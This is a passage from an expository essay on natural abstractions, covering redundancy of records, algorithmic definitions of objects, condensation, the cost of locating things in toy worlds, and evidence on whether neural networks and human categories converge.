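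The redundancy count also depends on how one divides up the environment, and *Redundant Records of the Past* raises the question of whether there is a natural way to do it. Suppose four environment bits are all copies of the system's bit. One could describe the same environment using the first bit and three variables that indicate whether each remaining bit differs from the one before it. The first bit still records the system, but the other three variables are always 0. The number of records has dropped from four to one, although nothing physical has changed. For the tree, the positions of the photons supply an obvious division. The theory also needs someone to specify which part of the world is the system. Given a tree, it can explain why the tree's position is a public fact, but it doesn't explain why the tree is one thing.

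### Patterns that compress

The philosopher Daniel Dennett addressed that problem in 1991 by proposing that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every detail. Petersen's *Toward an Algorithmic Metaphysics* turns this into a definition of an object for a very simple world, a row of perhaps a million cells, each black or white. The ends of the row join to form a circle, because otherwise cells near the left end would have shorter descriptions than the rest, as the men in low-numbered rooms did.

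An object in this world is a stretch of neighbouring cells. If x is the contents of a stretch, the stretch is an object when it meets three conditions:

- **Compressible:** K(x) is less than the length of a program that simply lists the cells.
- **Minimal:** no way of cutting the stretch into pieces gives pieces whose description lengths add up to K(x) or less.
- **Maximal:** no longer stretch that contains it has a description length of K(x) or less.

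K(x) here counts the bits a program needs to produce the contents of a stretch, starting at its left end, and doesn't include any bits for where in the circle the stretch lies. A locating program only has to specify that position. In a circle of a million cells, about 40 bits are enough to specify where any stretch begins and ends, even if its contents are 1,000 random cells that no program can compress. Such a stretch would take fairly few bits to locate but would still not be an object.

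Petersen's main example is a run of 10,000 black cells next to a stretch that encodes the first 10,000 digits of pi. Each is compressible, since a short loop can print the run and another short program can calculate the digits. The pair is also compressible, but Petersen argues that it fails the minimal condition, because a program for both is no shorter than the two separate programs combined. The pair is analogous to a desk together with the Eiffel Tower. The run of black cells is a single object, because one loop can print all of it, while printing its two halves separately takes two loops. According to Petersen, the left half of the run is not an object, because the whole run takes no more bits to describe.

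The definition also allows objects to form larger ones. Suppose 5,000 black cells are followed by 3,000 white ones, and this repeats six times. Each stripe is an object. The whole pattern is also an object, because one loop can print it using fewer bits than describing every stripe separately, though more than describing a single stripe. With only two stripes and no repetition, describing them together saves no bits, so they don't form a larger object. Objects can also overlap. The first 11,806 binary digits of pi end in sixteen identical cells. If 9,984 more of the same cells follow, the sixteen belong both to the expansion of pi and to a run of 10,000.

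Petersen acknowledges a flaw in the maximal condition. The number 1,000 takes about three fewer bits to write than 10,000, so a run of 1,000 cells inside a run of 10,000 has a slightly shorter description than the whole run. Strictly, the condition fails to exclude the shorter run. One could ignore differences in description length smaller than the logarithm of the difference in the number of cells, but Petersen considers this a clumsy fix for a shallow problem.

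A more serious problem with the minimal condition is that it may count the run and the digits of pi as one object. Both programs in the main example contain the number 10,000, which takes about 13 bits. A joint program can include the number once and use it twice, but it also needs an instruction to run one part after the other. The run and the digits count as one object if the joint program is shorter than the two programs combined, which depends on the machine.

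Numbers of different sizes would avoid the coincidence in the row of cells, but real things always share something, as the drinks in the bar did. For example, a joint program for a desk and the Eiffel Tower would describe the physics of atoms once instead of twice. Unless programs can use this shared background without it counting toward their length, the condition meant to exclude arbitrary pairs would admit nearly all of them.

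Petersen extends the three conditions to properties, which are sets of possible objects. A set qualifies if its shortest program is shorter than the programs for its members combined, if splitting it saves nothing, and if no larger set containing it has an equally short program. The set of all long black runs is a plausible property, but the set of long black runs plus one expansion of pi is not. This extension connects objects with Kolmogorov's two-part descriptions. Petersen proves that a set meeting the last condition is a property if one of its members has a two-part description, using that set, as short as the member's shortest program.

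Which stretches count as objects depends on the cells and their order. If we rearranged the cells at random, the black cells would be scattered round the circle, and any stretch containing them all would contain many other cells too. Petersen's paper also deals only with the world at a single moment and leaves objects that last through time for later work. Its definition starts from the space itself and determines which stretches are objects, whereas natural latents start from two parts of space or two moments.

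### Storing answers to questions

A short program can be a poor guide to the separate things it describes, because compression often mixes information about them together. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, sets a different goal for descriptions. *Condensation*, an essay that explains the theory, compares it to running an information desk. Visitors may ask questions from a fixed list, and the clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched.

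Notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations. If each notebook includes that material, anyone who asks about both subjects has to fetch it twice. It is better to put it in a third notebook with both tags.

Three coin tosses, A, B and C, illustrate the costs. Visitors may ask for X (A and B), Y (A and C), or both.

| How the clerks store the answers | Bits fetched for X | For Y | For both |
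|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for X and one for Y | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Everything in a single notebook | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A in a shared notebook, B and C in their own | 2 | 2 | 3 |

No method can fetch fewer bits on average than the entropy of the answers, which is 2 bits for X, 2 for Y and 3 for both. The last arrangement achieves this minimum for every possible request, so it is best no matter which requests people make most often. Such an arrangement is called a perfect condensation. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, and the score for a request is the sum of the entropies of the notebooks fetched. Each notebook's entropy includes only the information it adds to notebooks with more tags, because the clerk always fetches those with it.

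Eisenstat's main theorem applies when two people organise the same answers independently. If both systems are perfect, then for any group of questions, the notebooks tagged with every question in the group, taken together, contain the same information in both systems. In the example, the notebook for both X and Y must contain A in some form. Individual notebooks with fewer tags can still differ. One person might record B, and the other might record whether B is different from A. Neither entry determines the other, but combining either one with A gives the same information.

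An approximate version of the theorem applies to systems that are close to optimal. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat says that, under related conditions, the latents in two good systems should match one to one if the sets of questions that different latents help to answer are sufficiently distinct. Without that requirement, a small group of latents in one system determines each latent in the other.

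A random walk, which moves up or down one unit at each step, illustrates the looser kind of match. Two people can summarise the walk by recording its height halfway along, then partway along each half, and so on. If they choose slightly different places to measure, none of their records will match exactly, but a few of one person's records are enough to estimate any one of the other's quite well. This looser match is still useful, though it would make one particular concept harder to look up in another agent's model.

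Condensation can handle overlapping similarities, such as those between a child and two unrelated parents, for which no natural latent exists. In the example with U, V and T, a perfect condensation puts each of the three bits in its own notebook, tagged with the two variables that contain it. It also keeps the information that belongs to only one variable, which a natural latent leaves out. A natural latent corresponds to the simplest arrangement, with one notebook for everything and a private notebook for each part.

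Some sets of answers have no perfect condensation. Suppose two questions have independent random bits as answers, and the answer to a third is whether those bits differ. Any two of the answers are independent, so a notebook shared between two questions would contain something useless for one of them. But with three separate notebooks, a visitor who asks all three questions must read 3 bits, even though the answers contain only 2 bits of information because any two determine the third.

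The theory depends on the assumption that visitors can ask several questions at once. If they could ask only one at a time, the clerks could write a separate notebook for each question and never fetch anything twice, so they would have no reason to collect the information that the answers share. *Condensation* admits that this assumption is hard to justify except by its results. The theory also leaves out how much work the clerk must do after fetching the notebooks, just as description length leaves out running time.

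A version that uses strings of text instead of probabilities handles single coin tosses poorly. *Condensation and relevance* points out that recording one toss takes a whole bit, even if the coin lands heads 99.999 per cent of the time, so writing the coin's bias in a notebook saves nothing. If each question asks about 1,000 tosses of this coin, the answer contains only about 0.18 bits of information on average, and knowing the bias becomes useful. Batching rolls in the same way made a die's bias easier to recover. The essay suggests giving symbols different lengths, so that "heads" could take far less than a bit, but leaves the details open.

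Condensation takes the list of questions as given. The two people must agree on the questions, though they need not already agree on the answers, and the list determines which things are treated as separate objects. If every question about a pair of shoes concerns both shoes, the clerks have no reason to separate the left from the right. Once visitors can ask about the left shoe alone, keeping everything in one notebook means fetching unneeded details about the right shoe.

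## Whether cheap to locate means natural, and the reverse

An object's locating cost depends on the length of the shortest program that can find it, while a natural latent depends on what separate parts of the world have in common. Neither definition depends on the other, so any link between low locating cost and naturalness must come from how the world is arranged. In a simple enough world, one can calculate both and compare them.

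### A world of a million cells

Suppose a world consists of 2²⁰ numbered cells (about a million), each holding a string of 64 bits. Its designer tosses a coin 64 times to make a pattern, P, and copies it into 1,024 cells chosen at random, leaving out cell zero. Every other cell gets a fresh random string. Call the string in cell zero Z, and the fresh string in some unremarkable cell near the middle Q. The chance that any two of the fresh strings match is about one in 30 million, so Z and Q almost certainly occur only once each.

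A locating program receives the finished list of cells and must output one of these strings. Every such program needs an instruction to read a cell, which adds the same few bits to each program, so the comparison depends on the address.

Q has an ordinary 20-bit address. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that most members of a large set have no description much shorter than their position in a list. Here, programs shorter than 15 bits can locate at most about 3 per cent of the strings that occur once.

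P can have a shorter address because the address can point to any of its 1,024 copies. For example, a program can look only at cells whose numbers end in ten binary zeros. There are 1,024 such cells, so 10 bits are enough to pick one, and on average one of them holds P. There is about a 37 per cent chance that none does, in which case a different ending will work and adds a bit or two to the address. Z needs almost no address, since the program can read the first cell.

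Writing out any of the three strings would take about 64 bits, because coin tosses don't compress. Giving a string's address takes fewer bits only because the world is small. In a world of 2¹⁰⁰ random cells, an address takes 100 bits, but chance alone would produce about 2³⁶ copies of any given 64-bit string. Since any copy will do, locating the string takes 36 fewer bits, or about 64.

Things that are easy to locate are not always natural. Z is the easiest of the three strings to locate, and the universal prior gives it about a thousand times the weight of P, but no other cell contains any information about it. P is the only one of the three that other cells record, and it is easier to locate than Q, as one would expect if natural things were easy to locate.

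Z is easy to locate because the cells are numbered. Petersen joined the ends of a row of cells to avoid this problem, and in a ring with no first cell, locating Z would take as long a program as locating Q. But a program could still output the string with the most ones, or the string that is largest when read as a binary number. These programs would be nearly as short as the one for Z in a numbered row, and no other cell would record these strings either. Such exceptions are rare, but they are what an agent looks for when it looks for the shortest program.

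### Why copies are cheap

The saving in bits from copies doesn't depend on this way of writing addresses. Each of the 1,024 full addresses is a 20-bit program that outputs P, so each has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and together they have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) sets out the coding theorem, which implies that a single program of about 10 bits also outputs P. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) similarly shows that a string with 2ᵏ two-part descriptions of a given size has another that is about k bits shorter. Both results allow for extra terms that could easily exceed 10 bits, so they prove little about a world this small, but they become useful when the number of copies is extremely large.

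*Problems with the Universal Distribution*, a note on weighting observers, applies a related rule to moments of experience. It multiplies the universe's weight by the fraction of its resources that the experience uses. The copies of P fill about a thousandth of the cells, so this fraction is again about 2⁻¹⁰.

A compression test also detects the copying. Storing P once and listing where its copies are takes about 54,000 fewer bits than storing all 1,024 copies separately.

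A program can also find P without any address, by outputting whichever string occurs most often. This program stays the same length as the world grows, so in a large enough world it is shorter than an address. But it would work just as well if P occurred twice and every other string occurred once. The program is short because repetition is unusual in this world. If a billion patterns had the same number of copies, the program would need an index of about 30 bits to choose one.

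Something can also have many copies and carry no information. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) describes a grid in which a cell containing 0 switches to 1 if any neighbour contains 1. A single 1 spreads until it fills the region around it. Every cell there then records the same value, but if that is the only possible outcome, you learn nothing by reading them.

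### Scrambled copies

Suppose the designer scrambles each copy of P with its own random 64-bit key, flipping a bit of P wherever the key has a 1. The keys are the same in every possible version of the world, while P varies. Flipping the same bits again restores P, so each of the 1,024 cells determines P exactly. The redundancy condition in *Natural Latents* doesn't limit how complicated the functions that recover P can be, so P satisfies it.

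But locating P now takes a longer program than writing it out. Without the keys, the finished list of cells contains no information about P, because each scrambled copy is just another random string. A program that recovers P from a cell therefore has to contain that cell's 64-bit key as well as its address.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* proves that applying a decoder to a string adds at most about the decoder's length to the description length. Doubrovinski gives a reason to use this measure: up to logarithmic terms, the conditional description length K(y|x) is the only effective measure of how far x determines y that is consistent with counting and includes the length of any program that re-encodes the strings.

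The string version of natural latents also includes the decoder. The remainder for each cell is its key, and P and the key together take 128 bits, while the cell alone takes only 64, so P fails. Description length therefore gives the same result as the string version of the theory, but not the probabilistic version.

A long decoder adds little to the length of the locating program if the world program already contains it. If the keys were part of the laws of this world, a program given those laws could use them. Physics provides some real decoders this way, such as the rules by which a lens forms an image. Memories may be harder to decode, because two people who remember the same tree probably store it in quite different patterns of neural connections, so a program that reads one memory may not work on the other.

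Redundancy, like description length, does not measure running time. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of the research that led to natural latents, gives the example of a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output still determines the input, so their mutual information is as high as possible.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a related criticism of both Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures of information. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by simple rules, by simulating every cell. An observer with less computing power does better to learn which shapes emerge and how they interact. This suggests that some abstractions are natural only for agents with limited computing power. A search for short programs is less likely to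 find these abstractions if it ignores running time.

### Choosing labels and parts

If the designer scrambles every copy with the same key, the cells contain 1,024 plain copies of a different string, P′. Because the key is fixed, P and P′ determine each other. Both are natural latents over the cells, and under the theory they count as one variable with two labels. But locating P′ takes about 10 bits, while locating P still takes about 64.

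If we prefer short programs, we can therefore choose between labels that the natural latent conditions don't distinguish. For example, we would choose an ordinary temperature scale over one that shuffles the degrees at random. The preference helps less in choosing between temperature and minus temperature, because their programs differ by only a few bits. That choice matters more to an agent. Both are the same natural latent, but an agent would heat the gas to maximise the first and cool it to maximise the second.

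Program length might also separate quantities that the theory doesn't distinguish. Any small patch of a spinning gear is enough to determine both the gear's temperature and its rotation speed. *Natural Abstractions* points out that a mixture of the two is equally redundant, although an arbitrary mixture isn't a natural abstraction. The mixture has a slightly longer program than either quantity alone. But a pendulum's total energy also has a longer program than its kinetic energy, and physicists have good reason to treat total energy as a single quantity.

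The theory also takes the division of the world into parts as given, but dividing the same system differently can remove its redundancy, as it did for the records of a quantum system. In an example from *Natural Abstractions*, two particles are always on the same side of a central point, so the position of either reveals the side. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and separation instead. The centre of mass still reveals the side, but the separation may not.

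The same difficulty arises with real data. *elementary condensation*, an essay applying the theory of condensation to language models, treats each position in a short text as a part and looks for information that the positions share. With 50,000 openings of children's stories, one feature of a model's internal activity responded to "once upon a time there was a" and was informative about every word in that phrase. With random 12-token passages from the web, the method found almost nothing. The essay attributes this to the passages not lining up position by position, so the result doesn't show that web text lacks shared structure.

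Description length may help to choose the parts. Hu judges a division by its excess information, which is the total description length of the parts, each described separately, minus the description length of the whole. Suppose a desk's lasting features take 1,000 bits to describe, the Eiffel Tower's take 5,000, and each object also has 100 bits of new detail every day. If we ignore what the two objects share, describing both on two days takes 6,400 bits.

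If we divide this by day, each part contains both objects and takes 6,200 bits, so the excess is 6,000 bits. If we divide it by object, the desk takes 1,200 bits and the tower takes 5,200, so there is no excess. The division by object therefore scores better on this measure, although the division by day is the one that made the pair a natural latent.

This only partly solves the problem. An undivided world has no excess information either, so the measure can't determine how finely to divide it. A natural latent also needs parts that share information, but the measure counts shared information against a division. One would have to use the measure to separate the desk from the tower, then divide the desk by day to find which of its features last.

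### Seven cases

The table applies four tests to seven cases. Mutual information means the information a thing shares with the rest of the world, unless noted otherwise. Compressibility is Petersen's test for a single object. The gas is in a sealed container. The diary has no copies, its writer is dead, and nobody else has read it. The three bits are the results of separate coin tosses, and the centre of mass is that of all the matter in a finite world.

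| Case | Locating cost | Mutual information | Redundancy | Compressibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a gas | Low, given the gas | About 35 bits between its two halves | Yes | Very slight |
| A star | Fairly low | High | Yes | Yes |
| A particular person | High | High | Yes, for many traits | Yes |
| An unread diary | High | Low | Only across time | Yes |
| Parity of three bits | Low, given the bits | 1 bit with all three, none with one or two | No | No |
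| A desk plus the Eiffel Tower | High | High with the world, low with each other | Only across time | Separately, but not as a pair |
| Particle nearest the centre of mass | Very low | Very low | No | Nothing to compress |

Only the star does well on every test. Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent, but it carries very little information. Half a litre of air contains about 10²² molecules, which is enough to fix the temperature to about one part in 10¹¹. The two halves of a litre of air therefore share only about 35 bits of information about it. Recording the motion of every molecule would take more than 10²² bits, so recording the shared temperature once instead of twice barely shortens the description. A test that counts shared bits would rank temperature far below a page of text that exists in two copies.

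Locating a person takes many bits, even though the person is well recorded. Several trillion cells in the body contain copies of the same genome, and other people's memories preserve much of the rest. As with P, the copies shorten the address, and four trillion of them save about 42 bits. But a program still has to recognise a genome in a model made of fields. Everyone else's body is full of copies too, so copying doesn't distinguish this person. A star also needs an index, but the program that detects it is probably much shorter.

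The diary resembles Q. Nothing outside the diary reveals its text, so the text isn't redundant if the parts are the diary and the rest of the world. But the ink lasts, so the text is redundant if the parts are the diary today and the diary tomorrow, since each reveals it. The text is also compressible, whether or not anyone copied it, because English spelling and grammar make some letters predictable from others.

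Parity records whether the number of heads in the three tosses is odd. A very short program can compute it, but any one or two of the tosses give no information about it. With parity added as a fourth bit, any three of the four bits determine the remaining one. Hu bases a theory of concepts on this kind of relation, in which all the other parts together must determine each part. Redundancy is much stricter, because each part alone must determine the variable.

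High mutual information doesn't guarantee redundancy. Two variables, like the coin toss and its imperfect copy, can be highly correlated "and yet have nothing explicitly in common" (*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems*, 2015). *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (2017) describes the same problem for strings. Two pairs of strings can have the same description lengths, both for the individual strings and for each pair as a whole, even though a program can extract all the shared information as a common string from only one of the pairs.

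For example, the two strings with a common beginning took about 2,000 bits each to describe and 3,000 together. The lengths are the same if one string specifies a random point in a finite plane with 1,000-bit coordinates and the other specifies a random line through that point. The point and the line also share about 1,000 bits of information, but no 1,000-bit string contains that shared information.

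The desk and the tower are each well recorded, and the tower appears in millions of photographs. The pair passes the redundancy test only because both objects last.

The particle nearest the centre of mass resembles Z. A program can find it without an index by calculating the centre and taking the nearest particle. Being nearest leaves no trace elsewhere, and a moment later a different particle may be nearest. Ease of location is the only one of the four tests that favours it.

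### When the two agree

A natural variable takes few bits to locate if at least one of the parts takes few bits to locate and a short decoder recovers the variable from that part. If locating the part takes a bits and the decoder takes d bits, locating the variable takes at most about a + d bits, plus logarithmic terms. This follows from the theorem about decoders in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*. Temperature meets both conditions once a program has located the gas.

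A long decoder may not matter if the world program can generate all possible histories, not just one. A search program can run through them, list every pair of values that two parts take together, and link the values in each pair. Values connected by a chain of links form a group, and these groups are the finest labelling that either part alone always determines. If the parts have an exact natural latent, this labelling is equivalent to it.

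The search program has a fixed length, so the description of the natural latent is at most a constant longer than the description of the parts. In the world with separate keys, the program would contain no key but would still recover the information in P, under a different label, after an absurdly large number of steps.

This argument is not a published theorem, and it covers only exact natural latents with finitely many values. A program would still have to specify the parts. To find friendship this way, it would presumably have to locate two friends first, which may be no easier than locating friendship.

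The claim that things that take few bits to locate are natural needs stronger conditions. It holds for copying if every locating program is an address of the same length. Adding up the weights of the addresses then shows that a string with N copies among M cells takes log₂(M/N) bits to locate, so the string with the most copies takes the fewest. No general-purpose programming language meets this condition, because every such language has short programs that locate the first cell, the largest string or the nearest particle.

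A more practical approach is to discard every candidate that other parts of the world don't record, then choose the one with the shortest description from the rest. That would exclude Z, the largest string and the particle nearest the centre of mass. Any remaining candidate with a short description would be redundant, but only relative to a particular choice of parts, and it would still have to satisfy the mediation condition to be a natural latent. This proposal is informal, and nobody has proved that the shortest remaining candidate would be one that people recognise.

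A limit on running time would probably make the two tests agree more often for real agents. Under such a limit, a variable recoverable only by reversing a one-way permutation would count as neither easy to locate nor redundant. This argument is also informal, and the theorems about copies and decoders would need new proofs under a time limit.

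## Whether people value natural abstractions

An agent that kept only the candidates recorded elsewhere in the world, and chose the shortest of them, could still end up with something nobody wants. How likely this is depends partly on how many of the things people care about are natural abstractions. In Wentworth's account, an abstraction summarises the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are small summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same ones.

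*Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. Noise soon obscures the effects of each moving hair on the cat, so the mouse couldn't use information about the hairs even if it had it. The cat's position and direction have more stable effects, and any creature with an interest in the cat would need to track them. This argument is about what minds represent, which is a separate question from whether they value what they represent.

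### Learning a word from a few examples

A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images. A rule for sorting them into dogs and non-dogs could give either answer for each image. Someone who considered all such rules equally likely would need a label for practically every image, but a child can learn the word from about five examples. Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits, which is enough to choose between 32 rules. If one object in a thousand is a dog, a teacher who points one out supplies about ten bits, but five such examples still supply only about 50. As Wentworth and Lorell argued, the child must have narrowed down the candidates beforehand. Strangers must also have narrowed them down in much the same way, or they couldn't use the word with each other.

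This is strong evidence that people share a short list of candidates, but the list may come partly from what people already have in common. A child who learns "dog" already knows about animals, heads and legs, and has the same kind of brain as the teacher. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a test in which people match the invented words "bouba" and "kiki" to a rounded shape and a spiky one. Across 25 languages, about 72 per cent of responses match the expected shape, and the effect is reliable in 17 of them. Neither name is correct for either shape, so the agreement presumably comes from how people perceive sounds and shapes. *Natural Abstractions* accordingly treats similarities between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

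### Convergence between trained networks

Artificial neural networks offer a better test because they don't share our ancestry. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the hypothesis with evidence that vision and language models share distinctions that match human judgements.

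Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) examined how detailed the agreement is in *Back into Plato's Cave*. For each captioned image, they compared the image's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model with the caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model. The overlap was 13.5 per cent in a collection of 1,024 pairs, about 14 times the chance level. In a collection of 15 million, it was 0.8 per cent, which is still thousands of times the chance level. But when both models were vision models or both were language models, the overlap was still 35 to 62 per cent in the larger collections.

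In a small collection, two models may agree on a car's nearest neighbour because there is only one other car. With more cars, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. But agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. The models therefore share broad categories but organise the members of each category differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

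Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the earlier evidence was an artefact of network size. Wider networks appear more similar by chance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match, which for two 30-layer networks is the best of 900. They shuffled the pairing of the inputs to measure how much similarity arises by chance, then corrected for it. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

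Koepke and colleagues respond that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is a coarse measure, so the agreement that survived may again be about broad categories. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace the dispute to different criteria. The original hypothesis is about a very demanding kind of agreement, but the main evidence for it uses a much weaker criterion.

The training data could also explain the convergence. Photographs and text record what people thought worth photographing or writing about, mostly at human scale and with instruments built for human senses. Two networks might both learn "chair" because people use chairs and talk about them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the agreement between language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to shared architecture and shared data statistics. The models agreed mainly in how they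 processed their inputs and less in the later stages that lead to an answer. Their agreement was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

This explanation is a problem for the claim that all kinds of minds would converge. It is less of a problem for a machine that only has to learn what people mean, since human data is the right data for that. But the evidence so far is about categories as broad as "car", and doesn't show that two systems would distinguish friendship from company in the same way.

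### Whether human categories compress well

If minds converge because they all need to save memory, human categories should be efficient compressions. In 2018, Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues tested this for colour words, with data from the World Color Survey. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) explains the design. Speakers of many languages named 330 coloured chips. Each chip has a meaning, which is a bell curve of colours centred on that chip and wide enough to cover colours that people find hard to tell apart. A speaker compresses these meanings M into words W, and a listener uses the word to work out the colour U. An efficient vocabulary minimises

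I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, and the second measures how much information a word gives the listener about the colour. β sets how much complexity a bit of information is worth. Identifying each of 330 equally common chips would take 8.4 bits, but a vocabulary of three words can carry at most 1.6 bits and one of eleven words at most 3.5. Varying β gives the most information that any vocabulary could convey at each level of complexity, which is called the information-bottleneck limit.

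The languages in the survey came close to this limit. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, names for containers and animals, personal pronouns, and grammatical markers of number and tense also come close to it. Colour terms elicited from language models lie near it too. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) applies the same method to words for relatives, but notes that the limits of eyesight determine how blurred each meaning should be for colours, and it is unclear what should determine this in other domains.

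These results are good evidence that languages compress well, but the limit on compression depends on human perception. Bees see ultraviolet light, so the best colour vocabulary for a bee would be different. More than one vocabulary can also be efficient. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) describes artificial agents that developed efficient colour terms by communicating with each other. Their categories differed somewhat from human ones in one experiment and were similar in another.

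In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about efficiency. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. They grouped more than 40 language models' representations of these items with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters matched the human categories at about 0.55 in each model's best layer. A model with 340 million parameters scored 0.60, which equaled or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times larger. The models matched people much less well on how typical items were within a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, but for most models the correlation with such ratings was below 0.2.

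Shani and colleagues measured inefficiency as the sum of two quantities. The first is I(X;C), the information that an item's category C gives about which item X it is, which is 3.3 bits for ten categories of equal size. The second is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its category. Human categories had a higher sum than the models' clusters at every number of clusters tested. The researchers suggest that people accept less compact categories because these support more flexible reasoning.

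That may be true, but this comparison can't show it. The distances come from the models' own representations, and k-means chooses clusters to make those distances small. Human categories would probably score worse even if they perfectly compressed what people know. The result therefore doesn't contradict the colour studies, which used human perception to measure distance. The weak match on typicality is more informative, and it fits what Koepke and colleagues found for images, which was broad agreement on categories but much less within them.

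### Natural or merely convergent

Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed Wentworth's programme in their 2023 paper *Natural Abstractions*. They agreed that abstractions are important but found that the theorems of the time supported few of the programme's main claims. No theorem implied that different minds would learn the same abstractions, and none showed that natural abstractions form a distinct set instead of blending into one another. Several results held only at infinite distance, whereas people deal with things at finite distances. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information before it reaches another galaxy.

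They also worried that there had been no major experiments in the nearly two years since Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Evidence from other researchers was mixed. In one case, networks with the same architecture learned different representations of the same algebra task, even when trained on the data in the same order.

Wentworth accepts that the hypothesis is mainly an empirical claim. The later theorems about natural latents answer part of the criticism, because they give error bounds for two ordinary parts of the world and don't require infinite distance. But they apply only to minds whose concepts meet the theorems' conditions. In a later review, one of the three critics stood by the objections but noted that the discussion with Wentworth had revealed surprisingly little disagreement on specifics, though a large difference in optimism remained. Another reviewer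 added that a theory about what all minds learn has to address how they learn, including which abstractions they can acquire with limited data and computing power.

In May 2026, the LessWrong essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed a weaker claim, that minds might share an abstraction because they face similar pressures and data, and stop sharing it when some feature of their design changes. Similarly, sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar shapes because they all had to swim fast, although their ancestors were very different. Squid live in the same water but look nothing like them, because the shark's shape depends on having a spine. Most evidence for natural abstractions fits this weaker claim equally well.

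The essay's main example comes from image recognition. A standard classifier and a person agree on ordinary photographs of apples, but an almost invisible change to the pixels can make the classifier label an apple as a toaster with high confidence. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers to label the same image consistently at several resolutions, and people could understand the errors that remained. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for instance, the altered image needed a dark outline, with the white of the cloud serving as snow. The human-like concept of a mountain could be learned from the data, but the network learned it only when it also had to be consistent across resolutions.

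One commenter doubts that the distinction is clear, arguing that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, and that practically every mind faces both. The toaster example suggests that these pressures may not be enough in practice, since the ordinary classifier was already good at its task. But a much better predictor might acquire the human concept without help. The example does show that agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence of a shared concept, and nearly all the evidence for convergence so far is of that kind.

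### Categories that depend on their users

Which categories are worth having also depends on a person's goals. Suppose one wild mushroom in a hundred is deadly and looks much like the others. Recording whether each mushroom is deadly takes an average of only 0.08 bits. For someone who eats wild mushrooms, this is the most important fact about them, but a machine that only photographs them would lose almost nothing by ignoring it. A measure of compression that treats all errors as equally bad would therefore leave out a distinction that people have died from missing. Giving worse errors more weight fixes this, but the weights have to come from the user's goals.

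"Weed" is an even clearer case. Weeds have no botanical property in common that garden flowers lack, and a plant can become a weed when it spreads from a meadow into a vegetable bed. The category is not arbitrary, since an observer could learn it by watching what gardeners pull up, but it is a much more natural summary of gardeners' behaviour than of plants. If many valued categories are like this, an agent that looks for natural abstractions in a physical model will find those categories only if people are among the things it has to predict.

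### Particular people, originals and private experience

Much of what people value is particular, such as a mother's own son or a collector's original painting. Such values can still fit the theory, because the lasting features of a person can be a natural latent between that person's states today and tomorrow. This helps explain how we recognise each other.

Exact copies are harder for the theory to accommodate. If a machine duplicated the son atom by atom, the duplicate would share every lasting feature that identifies him, and his mother could still care which of them she had raised. A painting and a perfect forgery likewise differ only in their histories, which are usually recorded elsewhere, such as in photographs and sale documents. If a fire destroyed all those records, the owner might still hope that hers was the original. She would then care about a fact with no usable record anywhere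 else, and such a fact fails the redundancy condition. Some people would happily accept the copy, but the theory gives no reason to think that the others are mistaken.

Private experience raises a similar problem. Suppose someone wakes in pain for a few seconds, goes back to sleep and never remembers it. Pain in general is probably a natural abstraction, since it recurs in many people and animals and we can learn about some cases by studying others. This episode leaves almost no trace, yet most people would say it was bad while it lasted. Ignoring whatever leaves little trace on the rest of the world may therefore be a reasonable way to choose which types of things to value, but it is a bad way to decide which instances count.

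The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, which they couldn't tell from real life while inside it. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them. People may refuse partly because they are attached to the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, many chose to stay. Still, plenty of people seem to want real friends and not convincing imitations.

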